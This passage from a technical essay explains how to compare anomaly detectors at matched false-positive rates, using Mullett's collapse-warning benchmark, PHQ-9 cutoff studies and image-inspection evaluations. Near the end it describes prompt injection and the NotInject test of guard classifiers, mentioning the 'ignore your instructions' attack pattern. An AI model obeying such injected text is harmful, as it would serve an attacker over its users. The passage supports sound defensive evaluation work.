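A contract can set the target false-positive rate as an exact value, such as 5%, an upper limit, such as 5%, or an acceptance band, such as 3% to 7%. A band admits only the settings whose observed rate falls inside it.

Comparing detectors at exactly the same false-positive rate is fairest, but a detector with tied scores or only a few settings may have no threshold that produces that rate. Choosing randomly between two settings can achieve it on average. Suppose one setting flags 2% of negatives and 40% of anomalies, and another flags 8% of negatives and 64% of anomalies. Using each setting on a random half of cases gives an average false-positive rate of 5% and an average detection rate of 52%. Changing the proportions can give any point on the straight line between the two operating points.

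If a detector has only one setting, with false-positive rate F and detection rate D, an evaluator can still raise its rate to α by adding random alarms. Each case that the detector leaves alone gets an alarm with probability

q = (α − F) / (1 − F),

and the detection rate becomes D + q(1 − D). Nobody has to toss any coins during an evaluation, because the formula gives the expected result. In use, randomisation is less attractive. The same reading might raise an alarm on Monday and not on Tuesday, and few people would accept a coin toss as the reason for an accusation.

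An upper limit is simpler and suits an operator who can tolerate only a certain number of false alarms. A detector that never raises an alarm meets the limit, but it doesn't distort the ranking because it finds nothing. However, a cautious threshold can make a good detector look weak. For CUSUM, setting the threshold at ln(γ) guarantees an average run length of at least γ. Getting exactly γ usually takes simulation, as Halme and Koivunen note. If one team uses the formula and another uses simulation, the first team's chart will probably take longer to raise a false alarm and longer to detect a real change.

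A band of accepted false-positive rates allows small differences between detectors without requiring randomisation. Its lower edge prevents a detector at 0.1% from being compared with one at 5% as if their rates were equal. But the lower edge can also exclude the best detector. A detector that finds 90% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 1% is better than one that finds 80% at 5%, yet a band of 3% to 7% includes only the second.

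A band also needs enough negatives. With 38 negatives, two false positives (5.3%) is the only count that gives a rate between 3% and 7%. Even a detector with a true false-positive rate of exactly 5% would flag two of 38 independent negatives only 28% of the time. Such a detector would need about 460 negatives to have a measured rate within the band 95% of the time.

### A benchmark that no detector passed

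Those figures come from a real contract in *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (Mullett, 2026). Mullett wanted to test whether feedback systems, such as markets or recommenders, show a common pattern before they collapse. In these systems, output affects later input. He expected disturbances to grow, recent behaviour to persist, and behaviour to become less varied.

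He tested this on two benchmarks. The first used minute-by-minute data for six US-listed funds and notes around the February 2018 collapse of products that bet against volatility and the March 2020 trading halts. Cutting the data into two-hour segments gave 16 event segments and 38 controls, some of them from volatile days without a collapse. The event segments are far from independent because they all came from those two crises.

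The second benchmark used the MovieLens-25M film ratings. Mullett replayed each user's rating history through a simple recommender and counted a collapse if the recommender failed to recover held-back films that the user had liked. Within 50 steps, 35,584 users had a collapse and 4,755 did not. Collapses were therefore 88% of cases, too common to be anomalies in the usual sense.

Changing the number of steps changes what counts as a negative. Of the 6,562 controls at 40 steps, at least 1,800 became events when the replay ran for 50.

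Mullett fixed the acceptance band at 3% to 7% before evaluating any rival detectors. He considered one false alert per 20 controls a plausible load for an operator, and he allowed two percentage points either side for sampling variation. A tighter band would have needed more market controls. With the 38 available, only a count of exactly two false alarms would fall within the band, so he treated the film benchmark as decisive.

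The competing detectors came from six standard families. One detects rising variance, and another detects rising autocorrelation, meaning that each value increasingly resembles the one before. CUSUM and the closely related Page-Hinkley method accumulate deviations. Matrix profile compares each stretch of a series with its nearest match elsewhere, and permutation entropy measures how irregular the ups and downs are. Mullett listed the settings for each family in advance and tested 105 settings on the film data.

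His own detector raised an alarm when, for three windows in a row, growth and persistence were above the 95th percentile of the control data and variety was below the 5th. The next table shows its results with those of the most relevant competing detectors.

| Benchmark | Detector | Controls flagged | Events flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | Autocorrelation, the closest to the band of those that raised alarms | 5 of 38 (13.2%) | 1 of 16 (6.3%) |
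| Markets | Permutation entropy, best setting that raised alarms | 14 of 38 (36.8%) | 4 of 16 (25.0%) |
| Markets | Mullett's detector | 0 of 38 | 0 of 16 |
| Films | Matrix profile, the closest to the band overall | 1.37% | 11.1% |
| Films | Mullett's detector | 0 of 4,755 | 0 of 35,584 |

None of the tested detectors had an accepted setting on either benchmark. Replaying the films for 40 or 60 steps didn't produce one either. The two market rivals in the table flagged a larger share of controls than of events, so those results give no evidence that they are useful.

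On the market data, Mullett also tried one-hour and three-hour segments. The closest autocorrelation setting flagged 8.0% of controls with one-hour segments and 13.0% with three-hour segments. Both rates were still outside the band, although a wider band would have included the one-hour result.

Mullett's own detector raised no alarms, which isn't surprising. Each of its three conditions holds for about 5% of control windows. If they were independent, all three would hold in only one window in 8,000, and the detector needs three such windows in a row. The conditions are probably related in real data, but a 5% cutoff on each measure doesn't give a 5% false-positive rate for the combination. Setting a threshold on the final alarm, counted in the units of the contract, would have avoided this.

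The study is a preprint by Mullett, an independent researcher. He discloses that he founded Loopzero, a company that has filed a provisional patent application on related monitoring methods. To his credit, he reported his own detector's failure as plainly as the others'.

He calibrated and evaluated the market thresholds on the same segments, with none held out. This matters less because no detector passed. If one had, its setting might have fitted those 38 controls by luck.

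### Too few false alarms

The matrix profile result is a good test of a false-positive band with both a lower and an upper limit. The method fell below the band because it raised false alarms on only 1.37% of controls, but it flagged events at about eight times that rate. An operator who could tolerate false alarms on 5% of controls would have no reason to object to the lower rate.

Adding random alarms would have brought matrix profile into the band. With F = 1.37% and a target of 5%, the formula gives q = 3.7%. The detection rate then rises from 11.1% to about 14.3%, nearly three times the 5% that random alarms alone would find. The extra alarms make the detector less useful, since they flag events and controls at the same rate, but they would have changed its status from rejected to accepted. The rejection therefore reflects the settings Mullett tried and doesn't show that matrix profile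 can't give warnings at a 5% false-positive rate.

Mullett replies that his contract tests whether a detector can reach the agreed band, "not which detector is universally superior". That describes the rule fairly, but reaching the band is a weak test. A detector with a continuous score can usually get close to 5% if the evaluator tries enough thresholds, so a failure may only mean that the list of thresholds had a gap. Mullett also says his theory would be weakened if rivals repeatedly reached the band without his warning pattern. A gap in a rival's list therefore helps his theory, and a contract should not give its author that advantage. The contract could let every detector adjust its threshold to meet the target rate on separate calibration data, or it could allow randomisation between the listed settings.

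The lists were also unequal later in the study. Mullett extended his own detector's settings from the 95th percentile down to the median to find the highest false-positive rate it could reach. He left the rivals' settings unchanged to keep the frozen results reproducible and to stay within the recommendations of the original method papers. He labels this analysis exploratory and doesn't use it to claim that his detector passed.

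The extended results show that the choice of target rate could matter a lot. On the 50-step film benchmark, the loosest version of Mullett's detector flagged 0.23% of controls and 7.5% of events. If we keep a random sixth of matrix profile's alarms, its false-positive rate also falls to 0.23%, but it finds only about 1.9% of events. If we instead add random alarms to bring both detectors to a 5% false-positive rate, matrix profile is ahead, with about 14.3% of events found against 11.9% for Mullett's detector. These figures are rough, because a properly chosen threshold would usually do better than randomly dropping or adding alarms.

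Having the same false-positive rate also doesn't show that either detector is any good. On the market data, the loosest version of Mullett's detector and one of the autocorrelation settings each flagged 9 of 38 controls, a false-positive rate of 23.7%. Each found 3 of the 16 events, while random alarms at the same rate would have found about 3.8.

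## What happens when the threshold or the acceptance band is changed after the results are known?

The matrix profile detector missed Mullett's acceptance band by less than two percentage points, so a slightly different threshold or band might have changed the verdict. This is easy to check because the scores already exist, but any such change is post hoc, meaning that someone chose it after seeing the results. What the new result can still show depends on whether they changed the threshold or the band.

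### Four changes and the claims they weaken

| Change made after the results | Claim it weakens |
|---|---|
| Moving one detector's threshold | The detector keeps to the agreed false-positive rate, and its rivals had the same chance |
| Widening the band | The accepted detectors ran at nearly the same false-positive rate |
| Shifting the band | The result holds at the rate the operator can tolerate |
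| Choosing among many settings by their test results | The chosen setting will do as well on new cases |

Suppose two equally good monitors would each find 60% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Their thresholds were set on small calibration sets, so their false-positive rates in the test are 0.5% and 2%. Under the equal-spread normal model used earlier, they find 50% and 70% of anomalies, respectively. Moving both thresholds to give a false-positive rate of 1% removes this misleading difference.

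Suppose a developer corrects only their own monitor, and only when its threshold turns out to be too strict. If its false-positive rate was 0.5%, correcting it to 1% raises the detection rate from 50% to 60%. If its false-positive rate was 2%, the developer leaves the threshold alone and keeps the detection rate of 70%. The monitor's detection rate averages 65% over the two cases, compared with 60% for an identical rival that nobody corrects. Correcting both monitors even-handedly also has a drawback. Someone has adjusted them until each had a false-positive rate of 1%, so that figure is no evidence of how they would behave on new negatives.

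Widening the acceptance band allows detectors with more varied false-positive rates into the same ranking. Under the same model, a single detector finds 76% of anomalies at a false-positive rate of 3% and 87% at 7%. The share of anomalies found by two identical detectors can therefore differ by 11 percentage points in a band of 3% to 7%, and by 18 points in a band of 2% to 8%.

Shifting a band without widening it keeps the detectors' false-positive rates about as close together, but it changes the rate at which they are compared. Mullett chose his band to allow about one false alert per 20 controls. A band of 4% to 8% is as wide as his, but its centre allows about one false alert per 17 controls. That may also be a reasonable load, but it needs its own justification.

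### A detector on the edge of the band

Mullett relaxed the acceptance band after seeing the results on his market data. None of the four detector families he called "fast" (rising variance, rising autocorrelation, CUSUM and Page-Hinkley) had met the original band at any of his three segment lengths. When he relaxed the band to either 2% to 8% or 4% to 8%, an autocorrelation setting qualified on the one-hour segments. Its false-positive rate was 8.00%, exactly the new upper limit.

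That rate can't come from the 38 controls of the main market benchmark, where three false alarms make 7.89% and four make 10.5%. Shorter segments give more controls, but Mullett's main text doesn't state how many. False alarms on 4 of 50, 6 of 75 or 8 of 100 controls would all give 8.00%, and 75 is the closest to twice 38. In each case, one fewer false alarm would have put the setting inside the original band, and one more would have put it outside both relaxed bands. The change in verdict therefore probably depended on a single segment.

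A limit that equals a detector's observed rate can look as if someone chose it to fit. Changing the band from 3%–7% to 2%–8% has an innocent explanation, since widening it by one percentage point at each end is an obvious thing to try. A change to 4%–8% is harder to explain that way.

The main text also gives no detection rate for the newly admitted setting, so readers can't tell from it whether the detector was useful. The closest autocorrelation setting on the two-hour segments did worse than random alarms would have. If the one-hour setting performed similarly, admitting it would add a useless detector to the accepted list.

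Mullett kept the original verdict, reported the exception, and said he did not claim the finding would hold under every looser band. The exception required changing both the segment length and the band from those in the main benchmark. On the two-hour and three-hour segments, no fast detector passed any of the bands he tried.

His relaxed-band analysis covered fast detectors on market data. Readers can use his published figures to try other bands on the film data, which he considered decisive. The next table shows which bands would include three settings that came close to the original band.

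| Band | Autocorrelation, one-hour market segments (8.00%) | Autocorrelation, two-hour market segments (13.2%) | Matrix profile, films (1.37%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% to 7% (original) | outside | outside | outside |
| 2% to 8% | inside | outside | outside |
| 4% to 8% | inside | outside | outside |
| 1% to 5% | outside | outside | inside |

Moving each edge of the acceptance band out by one point would not have changed the film verdict, because even the closest detector, matrix profile, missed the original band by 1.63 points. But a band of 1% to 5% would have admitted matrix profile.

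Mullett says a band of 1% to 5% would be "operationally desirable". He calls it tighter than the original 3% to 7% band and says it would need more controls than the market benchmark had. But the two bands are equally wide, and with 38 controls each contains exactly one possible number of false alarms (one for 1% to 5%, two for 3% to 7%). The film benchmark, with 4,755 controls, had more than enough for either. So his finding that no rival passed depends on where he put the band. Choosing 1% to 5% now would be as post hoc as choosing 4% to 8%, and it doesn't turn matrix profile's failure into a pass.

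### How much luck a band allows

With few controls, a detector's place inside or outside a band depends heavily on chance. If its true false-positive rate is p and the 38 controls are independent, the probability of exactly k false alarms is

C(38, k) pᵏ (1 − p)³⁸⁻ᵏ,

where C(38, k) is the number of ways to pick k controls from 38. Only two false alarms fit the original band. Two or three fit 4% to 8%, and one, two or three fit 2% to 8%. Adding up the probabilities gives each detector's chance of passing.

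| True false-positive rate | Passes 3% to 7% | Passes 4% to 8% | Passes 2% to 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 32% |
| 5% | 28% | 45% | 74% |
| 10% | 16% | 37% | 45% |
| 15% | 5% | 14% | 16% |

A detector with a true false-positive rate of exactly 5%, the target, can fail by bad luck, which is a fair argument for a wider acceptance band. Widening the band to 2% to 8% raises that detector's chance of passing from 28% to 74%, but it also raises the chance for a detector with a true rate of 10% from 16% to 45%.

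In either band, the detector with a true false-positive rate of 5% is only about 1.7 times as likely to pass as the one with a rate of 10%. Passing is therefore weak evidence of the true rate, and changing the band can't make up for having too few controls. The real market segments also provide less information than 38 independent ones would, because many come from the same few trading days.

With the 4,755 independent controls in the film data, a detector with a true false-positive rate of 5% would almost never have a measured rate outside 3% to 7%, and one with a true rate of 10% would almost never have a measured rate inside that range. If a verdict on these data changes when the threshold or acceptance band is changed, the new rule is therefore almost entirely responsible, rather than chance.

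### Choosing the luckiest of many settings

Trying many settings can have the same effect as relaxing the band, even when the band stays put. Suppose an evaluator runs ten settings, each with a true false-positive rate of 10%, and their false alarms are independent. Each has a 16% chance of landing in the original band, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.158)¹⁰ ≈ 82%.

With a band of 2% to 8%, it is over 99%. The evaluator could then report that the detector "has a setting at 5%", although every setting has a true false-positive rate of 10%.

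Settings of one detector are seldom independent, because a control that looks odd at one setting usually looks odd at the next. If all ten settings raised the same alarms, the chance of a pass would stay at 16%. In real cases the chance is between 16% and 82%, and it can't be determined from the number of settings alone.

Choosing the setting with the highest detection rate adds another bias. Suppose all ten settings have a true detection rate of 30% and the test has 16 events, as the market benchmark did. If the results are independent, the best of the ten will detect about 48% of the events on average. Reporting that figure would overstate the detector's performance by 18 points, even though nobody has moved a threshold or a band.

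The simplest remedy is to rerun the chosen setting on cases that were not used to choose it. A lucky setting whose true false-positive rate is 10% has only a 16% chance of passing the original band a second time, and its detection rate will tend to fall towards 30%. If no new cases are available, the evaluator can choose the setting on one half of the data and report results from the other, but the intervals for both rates will be wider.

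### Measured bias in a depression questionnaire

Medical researchers have measured how much choosing a cut-off after seeing the results overstates a test's accuracy. The PHQ-9 is a nine-question questionnaire about symptoms of depression. Scores range from 0 to 27, and people at or above some cut-off count as positive. Researchers compare the result with a proper diagnosis, then often report the cut-off that gave the best combination of detection rate and false-positive rate in their own sample.

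*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* tested the effect of choosing a cut-off after seeing the results by drawing many smaller studies from a pool of real participants. The best cut-off in the whole pool was 8. The researchers picked the best cut-off in each smaller study and compared its apparent accuracy with the pool's.

| Participants per study | Range of best cut-offs | Detection rate overstated by |
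|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 1.8 points |

The false-positive rate stayed within one percentage point of the true value. When every study used a cut-off of 8, fixed beforehand, the average detection rate also matched the pool's. The bias therefore came from using each sample's own data to choose its cut-off.

The detection rate was probably distorted more than the false-positive rate because a study of 100 people contains few with depression. If there are 12, each one changes the detection rate by about eight percentage points, and the search picks a cut-off that happens to fall just below several of their scores. The false-positive rate is calculated from the other 88, so it changes much less. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* cites Leeflang and colleagues' general finding that choosing cut-offs from the data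 often biases accuracy estimates, particularly in small samples.

Researchers can easily mistake this noise for a real difference between groups of patients. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2020), in an abstract for *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*, note that when a study's best cut-off differs from the usual one, researchers sometimes argue that their patients need a cut-off of their own. In random samples of 100 people from a single pool, the best cut-off ranged from 2 to 21, so chance alone can explain an unusual cut-off in one small study.

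When labelled anomalies are scarce, an evaluator can fit the threshold to a few lucky detections. Setting the threshold by the false-positive rate gives some protection, because it uses only the negatives. This protection is lost if the evaluator calculates detection rates at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, then reports whichever result makes their detector look best.

### Results that nobody published

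Leaving out results at other cut-offs causes a separate problem when someone combines several studies. In an abstract by Levis (2016) in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, the researchers started from a published meta-analysis of the PHQ-9. They obtained the original data for 13 of its 16 studies, calculated the accuracy of every cut-off in each one, and compared it with the published results.

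Eleven of the 13 studies had published results for the standard cut-off of 10, but only three to six had done so for any other cut-off. At 10, the detection rate from published results was close to the rate from the full data. At every other cut-off, the two rates differed by 5% to 15%, while specificity (the share of people without depression who test negative) differed by no more than 2%.

When the questionnaire found few of the depressed patients, authors tended to publish results around the low cut-off that suited their sample. Two hypothetical studies illustrate the effect, one reporting results around a low cut-off and the other, with higher-scoring patients, reporting results at high cut-offs.

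| Cut-off | Detection rate, study A | Detection rate, study B | Average of published results | Average of all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 72%, published | 92%, unpublished | 72% | 82% |
| 10 | 65%, published | 85%, published | 75% | 75% |
| 12 | 54%, unpublished | 78%, published | 78% | 66% |

*The diagnostic accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2 (PHQ-2)*, the protocol for a larger analysis, describes a 2012 meta-analysis of the PHQ-9 in which raising the cut-off appears to find more patients. That is impossible, since everyone who scores at least 12 also scores at least 10. The pattern appears because the meta-analysis averaged a different set of studies at each cut-off. The protocol also describes meta-analyses that filled gaps at the standard cut-off with results from other cut-offs. The researchers think the results at the standard cut-off were probably missing because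 it had performed badly.

A survey of anomaly detectors could go wrong in the same way. If some papers report detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate and others at 5%, the average at each rate covers only the detectors whose developers chose to report results at that rate.

### The submitted threshold and the best possible one

Speaker-recognition evaluations, such as those run by NIST, avoid having to choose between a threshold set beforehand and one set afterwards. They report both. A system compares voice recordings and scores how likely it is that they come from the same person. The cases to find are the true matches, and a false alarm means accepting a stranger. The evaluation turns the two error rates into one cost:

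cost = M × π × (1 − D) + A × (1 − π) × F,

where M is the price of a missed match, A is the price of a false alarm, π is the assumed share of true matches, D is the detection rate and F is the false-positive rate. The organisers announce M, A and π in advance.

The actual cost uses the threshold that the team submitted. The minimum cost uses the threshold that gives the lowest cost on the test data, which the organisers can find because they know the answers. Dividing both by the cost of a system that accepts nobody makes them easier to read, since a score of 1 then means a system is no better than accepting nobody.

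Suppose a missed match is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and 1% of comparisons are true matches. Two systems have normally distributed scores with equal spreads. The average scores for matches and non-matches are 3 standard deviations apart in system 1 and 2.58 apart in system 2.

| | False-positive rate as submitted | Detection rate as submitted | Actual cost | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
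| System 1 | 6.7% | 93% | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| System 2 | 1.1% | 61% | 0.50 | 0.49 |

System 2 is better as submitted, so a customer who can't adjust the threshold should buy system 2. System 1 has better scores, but its threshold is much too lenient, which accounts for the gap of 0.38 between its actual and minimum costs. Its developers should recalibrate it before they change anything else. Both costs should be reported, because the actual cost alone would hide how good system 1 could be, and the minimum alone would hide the problem with its threshold.

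The minimum cost is slightly too favourable, as the questionnaire cut-offs were, because it uses the threshold that works best on the same data used to calculate the score. But every system gets the same advantage, and the actual cost is reported alongside it.

Researchers in image inspection have been slower to test thresholds. In *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) released more than 8,000 images of eight inspection tasks, many of them with transparent or overlapping objects or very small defects. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on these images. Each team uploaded an anomaly score for every pixel and a version with its threshold already applied. The organisers ranked the teams by F1 on the thresholded version.

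They also made it hard to tune a threshold on the answers. Training images contained no defects, the correct answers for the official test sets stayed on the server, and each account could make only two submissions a week. These measures slow a search for lucky settings but don't prevent it, because a team can still make eight attempts in four weeks and pick the best. Teams could also delete entries from the leaderboard.

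The winning entry reached an F1 of 53.8%. Two older methods, PatchCore and EfficientAD, had reached only 3.7% and 15.4%. Their scores are much closer on the area measure described below, which needs no threshold. *SuperAD* (2025), which presents the fourth-place method, gives averages of 53.8% for PatchCore and 58.7% for EfficientAD on that measure.

Poor thresholds may explain much of PatchCore's low F1, but we can't prove it from these figures because the two measures weight defects differently. F1 counts pixels, so large defects dominate it, while the area measure gives every defective region equal weight. A cleaner test would compare the F1 at the chosen threshold with the best F1 at any threshold, as the speaker evaluations do with cost. The competition's organisers could have calculated this, since they collected both kinds of output.

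MSFlow, a third older method, became worse at telling defects from normal pixels when the test included changed lighting. Its F1 fell from 21.8% to 9.0%, which a threshold set under the old lighting could cause by itself. But *SuperAD* reports that MSFlow's score on the area measure, which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, also fell, by 51.1%. Resetting one threshold for all the images would therefore not have restored its earlier performance.

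### Moving the limit of an area measure

The area measure has its own false-positive limit, and moving that limit is one way to shift the band. *Anomaly Detection via Self-organizing Map* (2021) gives the usual definition. At each threshold, the share of each defective region that the detector flags is averaged over all regions, so a small scratch counts as much as a large stain. This average is plotted against the share of normal pixels flagged, and the score is the area under the curve up to a false-positive rate of 30%. The figures from *SuperAD* use the same measure with a limit of 5%.

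In an image of a million normal pixels, a false-positive rate of 30% means 300,000 wrongly flagged pixels, many times the area of any real defect. Most of the usual score therefore comes from thresholds that no factory could use. A limit of 5% excludes the worst of these thresholds but still allows 50,000 false positives, which is a lot.

Lowering the limit on the false-positive rate can't raise a score, because the ROC curve never falls as that rate rises. Cutting off the right-hand part of the curve therefore removes the highest values from the average. The partial AUCs of detectors P and Q from earlier, whose ROC curves cross, show how large the effect can be.

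| Upper limit on the false-positive rate | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 5% | 0.48 | 0.62 |

P loses 30 points and Q loses 11, so the winner changes. Someone who had seen both rows could choose a limit that puts either detector first.

On MVTec AD 2, EfficientAD averaged 58.7% up to a false-positive rate of 5%. Beyond that rate, its curve must stay between 58.7% and 100%, so its score with a 30% limit would be between 58.7% and 93.1%. The same reasoning gives PatchCore a range of 53.8% to 92.3%. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the 5% scores don't show which method would be ahead at 30%.

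The dataset's abstract reports that the tested methods stayed below 60% on average but doesn't state the limit, which is probably 5%. With a limit of 30%, EfficientAD could stay below 60% only if its curve were almost flat from 5% onwards.

This makes comparisons with older results easy to misread. Heckler-Kram and colleagues built the new dataset because the leading methods on earlier ones often differed by less than a percentage point, too little to rank them. If a method scores far lower on the new images with a 5% limit than on the old images with a 30% limit, some of the drop comes from the harder images and some from the stricter limit. Scoring both datasets at both limits would separate the two effects.

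### When a post hoc analysis is useful

Evaluators can still examine the results after they have their verdict. Post hoc matching can separate a detector's ability to rank cases from the quality of its threshold, as it did in the audit of the frozen encoders described earlier.

Checking other limits is also worthwhile because most limits are partly arbitrary. An operator may have a good reason to want a false-positive rate of about 5%, but rarely has one for accepting 7% and rejecting 8%. If a verdict changes between those two, readers should know. Calculating only what the contract specified would have hidden both the autocorrelation result at 8.00% and the effect of the band's position on matrix profile.

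These benefits depend on how the evaluator makes the change. A new threshold rule or band has to apply to every detector, because a correction made for only one gives it an advantage, like the five points in the earlier example. The evaluator also has to show results over the whole range of limits an operator might plausibly choose, since a single alternative may be the one that happened to work. The original verdict has to stay in place, because the contract cannot be used to reject any detector if a failed one can pass under a rule written afterwards.

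Mullett's relaxed-band analysis meets the last condition fully and the others only in part. He treated the fast detectors alike but didn't extend the analysis to matrix profile on the film data. In the main text, he names only two relaxed bands that changed the result, both of which raised the upper limit to 8%. Lowering the band to 1–5% would have changed the result on the benchmark he considered decisive.

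## How do hard negatives change the comparison?

A hard negative is a negative that resembles an anomaly in the features a detector is likely to use. For example, a pump that is starting up can vibrate much like a pump with a worn bearing, so a monitor that never flags steady running may flag most start-ups. Detectors that perform similarly on ordinary negatives can differ widely on hard ones, so the share of hard negatives in a test can determine which detector does better.

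Most fields have their own hard negatives. Surprising economic news can make prices swing wildly for a day without causing a market collapse. A programmer may ask a chatbot whether to ignore a warning, and the word "ignore" is also common in attacks that tell the chatbot to ignore its instructions. A repaired program may differ from its vulnerable version by a single line that checks the length of an input.

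### Hard negatives and similar cases

A subtle anomaly is a real fault that looks healthy, such as a bearing on its first day of wear. Missing it lowers the detection rate, whereas flagging a hard negative raises the false-positive rate.

A mislabelled anomaly is a real fault recorded as healthy. In a table of results it looks just like a hard negative, because the detector has flagged a case labelled normal. Someone has to inspect the flagged negatives before calling them hard, since some of the alarms may be correct.

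Harmless examples can also be mislabelled as anomalies. Datasets of software flaws often label every function changed in a security fix as vulnerable, although programmers may change the surrounding code at the same time. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier check of BigVul, a popular dataset, which found that only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable really were. A detector that correctly passes the mislabelled functions would have a lower measured detection rate as a result.

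Developers also use "hard negatives" to mean training examples, often ones the current model gets wrong. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), for example, tests whether training on harmless look-alikes reduces false alarms. Examples that a detector has trained on can't provide a fair estimate of its false-positive rate.

### A few hard negatives can reverse a ranking

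If a share h of negatives is hard, the overall false-positive rate is the weighted average

F = (1 − h) × F(ordinary) + h × F(hard).

Two example detectors, A and B, have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 in every group. The table gives each detector's mean score by group.

| Detector | Ordinary negatives | Hard negatives | Anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 3.5 |
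| B | 0 | 0.7 | 3 |

At a threshold of 2.33, detectors A and B both have a false-positive rate of 1% on ordinary negatives. A finds 88% of anomalies and B finds 75%, but A also flags 37% of hard negatives, while B flags 5%. If 10% of negatives are hard, A's overall false-positive rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 37%, or 4.6%, which is more than three times B's rate of 1.4%.

To bring both overall false-positive rates down to 1%, we must raise A's threshold to 3.31 and B's to 2.47. A then finds 58% of anomalies and B finds 70%. About 96% of A's remaining false alarms come from the hard tenth of the negatives.

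The ranking depends on h. At an overall false-positive rate of 1%, A is better if hard negatives make up less than about 4.4% of all negatives, and B is better if they make up more. Anyone whose real share is 10% would therefore choose the wrong detector if they used a test set with no hard negatives.

### Three ways to include hard negatives

An evaluator can set the thresholds on a realistic mixture of negatives, set them on ordinary negatives and report the hard ones separately, or limit the false-positive rate in every group of negatives. These methods give quite different results for A and B.

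| Threshold rule | Anomalies found, A | Anomalies found, B | Hard negatives flagged, A | Hard negatives flagged, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of a mixture with 10% hard negatives | 58% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| 1% of ordinary negatives | 88% | 75% | 37% | 5% |
| At most 1% in either group | 20% | 49% | 1% | 1% |

Using a realistic mixture shows how many anomalies each detector will find for a given number of false alarms, which is what operators usually want to know. The result is only as accurate as the estimate of h, so an operator who doesn't know h can't use this method with any confidence.

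Setting thresholds on ordinary negatives shows how each detector responds to look-alikes. Readers can put their own value of h into the formula to calculate their total number of false alarms. But the two detection rates, 88% and 75%, correspond to different overall false-positive rates, so they can't show which detector is better for an operator who also sees hard negatives.

Limiting the false-positive rate in every group protects the people or cases in each one. This makes sense when a false alarm harms the person flagged, such as a student accused of submitting machine-written work. Cui and colleagues' limit for each section of a website, described earlier, is one example. Such limits can greatly reduce the detection rate, as A's 20% shows, because the threshold used for every group must be strict enough for the hardest one.

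If the evaluator knows which group each new case belongs to, each group can have its own threshold, and the hard cases no longer raise the threshold for the ordinary ones. A pump controller starts the pump itself, so it can easily apply a separate threshold to start-ups. But a chatbot's operator usually doesn't know which group a prompt belongs to.

### When the proportions change

A threshold set on a mixture of negatives gives the intended false-positive rate only for that mixture. If the share of hard negatives rises from 10% to 20%, A's overall false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 2.0% and B's rises to about 1.3%, even though the detectors and the appearance of each kind of negative are unchanged.

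Keevers (2020), in *Uniform Calibration of Anomaly Detectors with Multiple Sub-Classes for Robust Performance*, studied this problem for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. He starts with normal cases in two well-separated groups, one with 97% of the cases and the other with 3%. A detector that flags the rarest values can flag nearly all of the 3% group and still meet an overall false-positive limit of 5%.

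His alternative is to build a detector for each group and set its threshold to give a false-positive rate of α on that group. The combined system raises an alarm only if every detector does. A normal case from any group can therefore cause a false alarm only if its own group's detector flags it, which happens with probability at most α. This limit holds whatever the mix of groups, and nobody has to know which group a new case belongs to. It requires accurate thresholds and a stable distribution of cases within each group.

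Keevers compared the two methods on simulated data with two overlapping normal groups. He kept the training data the same and varied the proportions of the two groups in the test data. With a single threshold, the false-positive rate was more than twice its nominal value when the first group made up less than 10% of the normal test cases. When the proportions shifted the other way, it fell below the nominal value. The combined detectors' false-positive rate stayed below the nominal value throughout, but they found fewer anomalies.

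The combined detectors may rank cases just as well despite that loss of detection. When the training and test proportions matched, the two methods had almost the same ROC curve, so the combined system was mostly operating at a stricter point on it. When the proportions differed, the combined system kept its performance and the single-threshold detector got worse.

Combining many detectors can lower the detection rate much more. In another experiment, Keevers built a detector for each of the ten handwritten digits and set each to flag about 20% of its own digit. He then removed one detector at a time and treated its digit as an anomaly. The remaining nine raised an alarm only if they all flagged an image, so a single detector that accepted the image was enough to suppress the alarm. With neural networks as the detectors, they caught more than 70% of the anomalies for seven of the ten digits.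 But they caught only 1% of the 1s, perhaps because networks trained to reproduce digits such as 4 and 7 also learn to reproduce straight lines.

### A market collapse and other volatile days

The volatile controls in Mullett's market benchmark came from the same funds and notes as the events, so a detector couldn't succeed just by telling one kind of investment from another.

Mullett reports that yes-or-no diagnostics did not separate the February 2018 collapse from these volatile controls. A continuous measure of how strongly his expected pattern appeared did better, most clearly against a control from 8 February 2018, during the volatility that followed the collapse.

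A yes-or-no diagnostic can hide a difference that a continuous score would show. If a collapse scores 0.9, a volatile day scores 0.6 and the cutoff is 0.5, both count as "yes", although a cutoff of 0.7 would separate them. The evidence for such a difference here is thin, since it concerns one crisis and Mullett treats it as a bounded exception. The 8 February control is also hard to label, because whether the aftermath of a collapse counts as a negative depends on when the collapse is considered over.

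### Harmless prompts that contain attack words

A prompt injection is text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. Developers use small classifiers, often called guard models, to catch such text before the language model reads it. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts, to test whether these classifiers simply react to certain words.

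The word list started with words that ranked much higher by frequency in known attacks than in harmless prompts. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, filtered the list, and three people with security expertise scored the remaining words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the chosen words, 113 for each number. After another automated check, people reviewed every sentence.

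Li and Liu report accuracy on NotInject, on other harmless prompts and on attacks. The next table converts these figures to the share of prompts flagged.

| Detector | Other harmless prompts flagged | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
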